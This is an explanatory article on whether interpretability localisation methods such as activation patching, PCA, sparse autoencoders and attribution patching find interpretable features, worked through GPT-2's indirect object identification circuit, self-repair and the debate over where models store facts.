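# Whether activation patching, PCA and other localisation methods find interpretable features in neural networks

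## What would it mean to find an interpretable feature?

An interpretable feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents and that a person can describe, such as "this text is in Korean" or "this name has appeared before". Researchers look for such features with localisation methods, which try to find where in a network, and along which directions of its internal activity, the network holds and uses a piece of information. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations as well as from its inputs and outputs. Two common methods are activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and measures the change in output, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of data points varies most.

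Whether these methods find interpretable features depends partly on how strictly one defines "feature" and partly on how networks store information.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running total as a residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and writes back to it. If h is the stream and the subscript counts layers, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

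h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The model assigns tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

The attention half of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and only heads move information from one token position to another. Each head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. Where the query and a key match well, the head attends to the key's position, meaning that it copies a transformed version of the information there into the current position's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) half processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses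 the result back to the stream's original size. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons, and one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model used for experiments in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its residual stream has 768 numbers per position, so you can picture an activation as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Large models have tens of thousands. A direction is an arrow in that space, and much interpretability research amounts to choosing directions. The activation's projection onto a direction is a single number that measures how far the point lies along it.

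### Three tests

The word "feature" has never had a settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include oddities such as "cat plus car". It could be any property a human understands, but a network might represent properties that nobody has a concept for yet. They leaned towards a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use a distinction from the philosophy of mind to show that people also apply the word to two different things, the content (such as Korean text) and the vehicle, which is whatever carries that content inside the network (such as a direction in the activations).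 Here a feature is a property that the network represents. Which direction or small subspace carries it is a separate question, and usually the hard one.

An interpretable feature also has a short description that does some work. One can ask three things of it:

1. Does the description predict when the feature is active, across varied text and on examples that somebody wrote to break it?
2. Does changing the feature change the output in the way the description implies?
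3. Does changing it leave other things alone?

The first two come from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which adds that the answers should agree. For the third, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure of specificity, which divides the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the total of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. The score depends on the choice of controls, because an intervention can look perfectly specific if it disrupts only behaviours that nobody measured.

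A feature that passes one test may fail another. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined candidate features in Gemma 2, an open Google model. They took the candidates from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each direction, they used the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens it most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that appear on that list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the highest-ranked token on the list after a neutral prompt.

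One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of about 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model wrote "school" again and again, as though the previous word had been "primary". A label based on the feature's activating examples would have correctly described when it fires, but not what amplifying it does. A "hair" feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, while amplifying it strongly produced "hair hair hair". The same direction can therefore pass the second test at one strength and fail the third at another.

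Few of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled had high values on both scores. I think this is partly due to the scoring, as it would be with any such measure. A feature that fires just before the word "hair" gets an input score of zero, but it might still have a good description.

### Where an effect arises, and what is represented there

If overwriting a layer's activations makes a chatbot stop refusing harmful requests, that locates an effect but does not show what the layer represents. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to distinguish what different kinds of evidence support. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there, though something else encoded in an earlier layer may cause both those activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes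 how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer contains the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks.

A site can matter simply because the model can't produce fluent text without it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes this point about a model's explanations of its own answers. It proposes replacing the information in question with a counterfactual version and checking that the output moves towards the counterfactual by more than it does under a matched intervention without that information. Information can also be present in an activation without anything downstream using it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the formation of a representation (whether a linear readout can recover the feature) from its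 use (whether replacing it changes the output to match).

### What the methods assume

Most of the methods assume that features are linear. On this view an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the current input. There is a decent reason to expect this. Layers begin with a linear operation, so a later neuron can pick out a linear feature in a single step. But the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features work this way, is false as a general claim about neural networks. Among the counterexamples that Lee and colleagues collect are the days of the week, which lie around a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A two-dimensional subspace can hold a circle, but no single direction can. The weak version, that some features are linear,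 is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim only becomes testable once it names the model, the location, the feature and the data.

Whether a method finds an interpretable feature can depend on which feature researchers look for. In one experiment, researchers applied linear classifiers to the activations of a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. The classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white. When the researchers used the classifiers to tell "my piece" from "your piece" instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

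Two further assumptions are both called sparsity. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active on only a small share of inputs, as a feature for Korean text would be in mostly English data. Circuit sparsity means that only a small share of the network's components matters for a given behaviour. Either can hold without the other. A task might depend on only three attention heads, even though the signal they pass along is active on every prompt. A rarely active feature could also have small effects on hundreds of components.

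Activation sparsity matters because it makes superposition possible. A 768-dimensional space can contain only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in toy networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA might. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

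Representing five features in two dimensions makes them interfere with each other. If the features are equal arrows in a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also gives a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along each of the other two. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81 readings but leaves the 0.31 readings as noise. This noise is tolerable if the features seldom occur together, but if they are usually all present, the readings become too mixed to tell the features apart.

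Superposition would also explain why one neuron may respond to unrelated things. Neurons are natural places to look for features, because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. (The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's outputs.) But if there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. Bricken and colleagues found one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

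A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues considered a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do.

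The methods rely on these assumptions to different degrees. The table includes subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns those directions by gradient descent.

| Method | Linear features? | Activation sparsity? | Circuit sparsity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of whole components | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for a short answer; otherwise many components each show a small effect |
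| Subspace patching and DAS | Needed: the feature must fit in a linear subspace | Not needed | Needed in part: the feature must matter at the chosen site |
| PCA | Needed | Not needed; many sparse features at once make it harder to read | Not needed, but the feature must account for much of the variation |
| Sparse autoencoders | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Reading single neurons | Needed, with the direction along the neuron's own axis | Not needed, though it helps | Not needed |

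### A worked example: indirect object identification

The best-known case of circuit sparsity in a language model is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analysed how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average. At a gap of that size, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, but this measure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a benchmark, puts the model's accuracy at about 80%, presumably by a stricter measure.

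Wang and colleagues used a variant of activation patching to trace the behaviour back from the output to 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", Duplicate Token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where. At the final "to", S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information and write it into the stream, where it enters the queries of the Name Mover heads. The Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to, and the signal reduces their attention to John, so they copy Mary. The signal contains the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect.

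Those 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% if each head is counted separately at every token position, so how sparse the circuit looks depends on the unit. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The account is still incomplete. When they disabled the Name Movers, backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They also searched for and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and they left the role of the MLP layers largely unexplained.

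Later work supports the position signal itself. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found directions in the S-Inhibition heads' output weights that carry the signal, and replaced a head's output with a scaled copy of one of them. Depending on the scaling, a Name Mover head avoided either the first name or the second, whatever the names were. So a single dimension out of 768 had a meaning that could be put into words, "avoid name one" or "avoid name two", and changing it had the effect those words describe.

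## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching measures how much a model's output changes when one of its internal activations takes the value it had on another prompt. On the IOI task, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose two prompts of equal length that differ in one respect. In the clean prompt, Mary and John go to the store and John gives the milk, so the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the milk, so the right answer is "John".
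2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with its stored clean value. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered activations.
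5. Record the new logit difference, and repeat step 4 with the next activation.

The usual score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes. If LD is the logit difference,

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and 1.4 after the patch. The recovery is (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 4.9 / 7, or 70%. The patch takes the model from assigning "John" about 33 times the probability of "Mary" to assigning "Mary" about four times the probability of "John".

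The scores of different heads need not add up to 100%, because components can interact or stand in for one another, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that a head is responsible for 70% of the model's behaviour. A score can also be negative if patching in the clean activation moves the model further from the clean answer.

### Choosing the contrast

Activation patching can only find components that behave differently on the two prompts being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching finds where the model handles the landmark if the other prompt is about the Louvre, and where it handles the language if the other prompt is the same sentence in Italian.

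They also list ways to corrupt an IOI sentence. Adapted to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", the main ones are:

| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and John … John | Alice | The identity of one name |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The identity and the position of the answer |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The identity of the answer, but not its position |
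| Mary and John … Alice | None | Whether a name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and whether one repeats |

The choice of corrupted prompt affects whether patching can reveal the S-Inhibition heads' position signal. In "John and Mary … Mary", the repeated name first occurs in second place, as it does in the clean prompt, so the signal is the same in both runs and patching between them cannot reveal it.

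*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, starts from the prompt "The number of a's in apple is" and changes the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. Either single change moves the right answer from one to two, but patching traces the word when the word changes and the letter when the letter changes.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much such choices change the results. They patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name and scored by logit difference, they detected only one of the three Name Mover heads, which write the answer. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of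 the method detected all three.

### Restoring a clean value or breaking a clean run

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary. The two methods can give quite different results.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the neuron restores the completion, but denoising the head doesn't, because the word "Peace"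 is still missing.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere. The Nobel circuit is a counterexample, because denoising its head leaves the output unchanged even though the head carries exactly the information that the word "Nobel" supplies. A successful denoising patch also needs careful interpretation. The neuron's stored value already reflects the head's output on the clean prompt, so restoring the neuron also restores the result of everything upstream that feeds it.

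### Zeros, averages, noise and other prompts

Zero ablation overwrites an activation with zeros instead of a value from another prompt. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on the activation's usual average as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation in their IOI work. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting models that score other models' answers, lists off-distribution activations as a limitation of patching, especially zero ablation.

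Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the result depends on which set is used. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats, because one does in every IOI sentence.

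A researcher can also create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the important tokens, then restore clean activations one at a time. An influential 2022 study of factual recall used this method and concluded that recall depends heavily on the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead swapped one subject for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the peak largely disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps, depending on how many layers they patched together.

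Noise may make such a difference because it breaks more than the information it is supposed to remove. On clean IOI prompts, the Name Movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged, but after noise the heads divided their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then recovered 104% of the logit difference after a swap and only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks swaps gave the sharper peaks. They still recommend swaps where possible, because both prompts are then ordinary text.

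Patching several layers together also exaggerates peaks. In the original setting with noise, patching windows of three, five and ten adjacent MLP layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching the same layers individually. Patching one layer at a time produced only a weak peak. Both the noise and the use of windows therefore contribute to striking plots of factual recall.

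### Choosing the metric

Many studies measure the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of metric can therefore change which part of the prompt looks important. In Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts with swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

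Measuring the effect of a patch by probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two such heads for IOI. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head counted as detected only if patching it lowered the probability by at least about 0.027. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, so that head went undetected. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used logit difference instead.

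Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, but it can count damage to the model as recovery. In the invented example above, a patch that broke the model, leaving it with no preference between the names, would move the logit difference from −3.5 to 0, which counts as 50% recovery. They therefore recommend checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately.

### Path patching

Patching an attention head changes the input to everything downstream. If the model's output changes, the head may have affected it directly or through a later head. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to tell these cases apart.

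"Interpretability in the Wild" replaced one attention head's output with its output from another prompt and passed the change only to a chosen receiver, either directly through the residual stream or through MLP layers. The other attention heads between the two kept their original outputs, and everything after the receiver was computed as usual. When the receiver was the output logits, replacing any of three heads in layers 9 and 10, called Name Movers, caused a large drop in the logit difference. When the receiver was the Name Movers' queries, the four heads with the largest effects were the S-Inhibition heads.

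*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a general formalism for claims about localisation. Testing every pair of components this way takes many more runs than ordinary patching, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream, moving to smaller components, and using path patching last.

### Attribution patching

Even ordinary patching takes a lot of compute, because it requires a separate run for every component at every position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B (an older Google DeepMind model) has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch.

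Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from gradients. Let M be the metric, a the activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ its replacement. Then

δ = a′ − a

effect ≈ δ · ∇ₐM

The gradient ∇ₐM gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number in the activation changes. Multiplying those rates by the proposed changes gives the estimate. For each pair of prompts, this takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, a computation also used in training.

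The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate from a to a′. This assumption often fails for attention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head gives one token an attention weight of 0.998 and the patch would reduce it to 0.12. The curve is almost flat at 0.998, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues found that such cases cause attribution patching to miss important components. It can also miss a component whose direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers, since a small error in estimating either effect can make the estimated total far too small. The researchers reduced these errors by recomputing the attention weights exactly and by blocking the gradient through each layer in turn.

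Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such repairs are incomplete, because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They add the next term of the Taylor series:

effect ≈ δ · ∇ₐM + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. One extra backward pass computes the product Hδ without forming the whole matrix. For large patches, the method divides the path from a to a′ into several steps and recalculates both terms at each step.

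The errors below measure how far the estimates differ from exact patching of attention heads. They are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
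| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Taking smaller steps fixed this. But no version did well on factual completion, where the corruption replaced a token with a random one, which may be a harder test than swapping two names.

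Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate as a warning that the estimate may be wrong. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3, and the correction raised it to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the warning flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those flags were right.

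Another remedy is to learn the errors from a few exact patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors on the same prompt tend to have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75–79%. Average effects over many prompts are easier to estimate than the effects on each prompt, so the method's apparently large advantage over the second-order results may be overstated.

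The reliability of uncorrected attribution patching also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) reports that attribution patching closely tracked exact patching in one robot-control model, GR00T N1.7, but not in another, π0.5. Even if the two methods agree well on a familiar model, some exact patches are therefore still needed to check a new one.

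### A map of OLMo-2

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used exact patching on a newer model, OLMo-2-13B. They gave it prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "linguist". A second prompt was identical except that it began with "the actor", so its answer was "actor". The sentences used 77 occupations and five verbs.

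The researchers stored the activations from the linguist prompt, then copied them into the actor prompt one at a time, at every layer and each of 14 token positions. For each patch, they measured how far the model's behaviour moved towards "linguist". In early layers, the effective place to patch was the subject of the first sentence. In late layers, it was the final "the", where the model predicts the next word.

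The two ends of this pattern follow from the architecture. Before the first layer, the runs differ only at the subject, so replacing the residual stream there is equivalent to changing the prompt. After the last layer, the next word depends only on the final position, so replacing the stream at that position just copies the answer. The informative results come from the layers in between, where the model moves the information from the subject to the final position.

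Zhang and McCoy then repeated the experiment with calculated activations. For each layer, they fitted a formula that builds an activation from the sentence's subject, verb and object, and used it to predict how a different subject would change the activation. Patching with these predictions gave almost the same map, with a correlation of 0.9998 in OLMo-2 and similar results in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. So on these sentences, the activations differ in a regular way that depends on the subject. But the researchers chose the categories of subject, verb and object in advance rather than discovering them by patching.

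The map is a grid of scores, one for each layer and position, for a single kind of contrast between prompts. Each patch replaced a whole activation, including everything that differed between the two runs at that point, so the map shows where an effect arises but does not identify the feature responsible. At the final position, for example, the patch might have transferred "the linguist did the seeing" or only "the next word is linguist", and either would produce a high score. Separating the two would require prompts where the subject and the next word differ, or a patch that replaces only part of the activation.

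## Does locating an effect show what is represented there?

The same head can score 0% or 100% when patched, depending on what other heads are doing, so a patching score is not a fixed property of the patched site.

### Redundant heads and heads that need each other

Suppose that heads A and B both feed a later component, and that each sends either the right signal or the wrong one. If one right signal is enough to produce the right answer, the heads form an OR gate. If the model needs both, they form an AND gate, like the two inputs to the neuron in the Nobel circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda work out what patching one head would find:

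| | Noising one head in a clean run | Denoising one head in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| OR gate | No effect, because the other head still sends the right signal | Restores the answer |
| AND gate | Breaks the answer | No effect, because the other head still sends the wrong signal |

Noising misses both heads of an OR gate, and denoising misses both heads of an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues that standard methods for finding circuits only partially detect OR gates, and proposes combining noising and denoising.

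A more direct test is to change both heads at once. If Y is the metric, then

interaction = Y(both changed) − Y(A changed) − Y(B changed) + Y(neither changed)

Here the right answer counts as 1, the wrong answer counts as 0, and "changed" means noised. The OR gate gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and the AND gate gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If the two heads' effects are additive, the result is zero.

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small contains something close to an OR gate. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the three Name Mover heads (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026), the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well had an effect 1.9 times as large as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

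Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head by activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. Their method ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows when the Name Movers are removed. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore works only if the researcher already knows which heads the backups back up.

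### Self-repair

Backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused the IOI backups. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

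Researchers measured the importance of each layer in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when one ablates the layer and lets everything downstream respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. For middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

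Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several models, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

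Possibly 30% of this self-repair involved no other head or MLP layer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. On this account, the later components were already responding to the ablated one and keep responding in the same way when its signal changes, so the ablation doesn't switch anything on.

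Their main experiment asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied those neurons' signal, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (its value on the opposite statement). They then fitted a line to each later component's contribution to the right verdict:

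contribution = own + γλ

A hypothetical component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing when λ is 1, so it looks dormant. When an ablation sets λ to 0, the component contributes 1, as a backup would, although the formula has not changed.

Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well. But the researchers chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other components. Seven of ten heads in the IOI circuit also fitted the pattern.

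*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similarly gradual response in Pythia-410M, where the backup response grew as the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. But when they removed only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to the backup heads' inputs, the backup heads hardly responded, or their contribution fell slightly. The backup heads therefore seem to depend on changes elsewhere in the model as well, and a fixed response to one direct signal wouldn't explain that.

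Whichever account is right, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

### Patching two sites at once

Suppose replacing head B's output changes the logit difference by 0.5. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show why patching one site at a time often can't determine whether the replacement would have the same effect after an upstream head A had changed.

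Suppose that a single number describes each head's output, a for A and b for B, and that B depends on A through a straight-line (affine) relationship. If a researcher patches A, B recomputes and lands on the line b = ma + c. If the researcher patches B, A keeps its clean value, a₀. All the single-site results therefore come from two lines, and the expression

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both of them. One could add any multiple of this expression to a formula for how the heads affect the output, and the new formula would fit the single-site results equally well. It would still make different predictions for patching both heads together.

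The number of such hidden possibilities grows quickly with the number of sites. With two sites, a cubic formula has ten coefficients, and single-site patching can fix only seven combinations of them, leaving 30.0% of the dimensions undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and 16 fixed combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined. Joint patching with four or more values at each site would determine all the coefficients. These percentages apply only to affine connections. No interaction below degree five can go undetected through the normalisation steps that Kadu and colleagues analysed, and no polynomial interaction can go undetected through a softmax (the function that produces attention weights).

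They then analysed 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each using a pair of attention-layer outputs. Single-site patching could in principle distinguish every cubic formula, because the recorded activations did not lie on exact lines. But in 171 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, by mean square, under joint patching as under single-site patching. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger than it was for 95% of randomly chosen interactions. They designed this analysis after collecting the data, and it measures how easily an interaction could be seen without testing whether the models contain one.

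To look for an actual interaction, they applied the four-part formula above to S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Replacing the S-Inhibition head's output changed the Name Mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of its usual size. This figure averages over many pairs of replacement outputs, and the largest change within a run had a median of 17.4%. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the interaction stayed within both size limits for all eight sentence templates. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most control interactions were too small to separate reliably from numerical error.

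This result supports reusing single-head measurements, but only in a narrow range of cases. S-Inhibition heads affect the Name Mover mainly by changing where it attends, and the experiment excluded that effect by fixing the Name Mover's output. It also didn't pair Name Movers with their backups, although Gong and colleagues found a large interaction between them in the same circuit.

### Where does a model store a fact?

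The best-known dispute about localisation concerns facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, the noise-based form of patching described earlier, and applied it to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

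Meng and colleagues also restored the stream in early layers while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring them then lost its effect, but holding the attention outputs fixed instead caused no similar loss. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

They tested this by editing the weights of a single MLP layer. Their method, ROME, treats the layer's second weight matrix W as a lookup table that turns a key vector k into a value vector v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key for "Space Needle", searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix so that

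Ŵk = v

while disturbing other associations as little as possible. On a standard benchmark, 99.8% of edits succeeded. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% on the same measure (though it did much worse on paraphrases), so a successful edit is not strong evidence that the method found the original fact.

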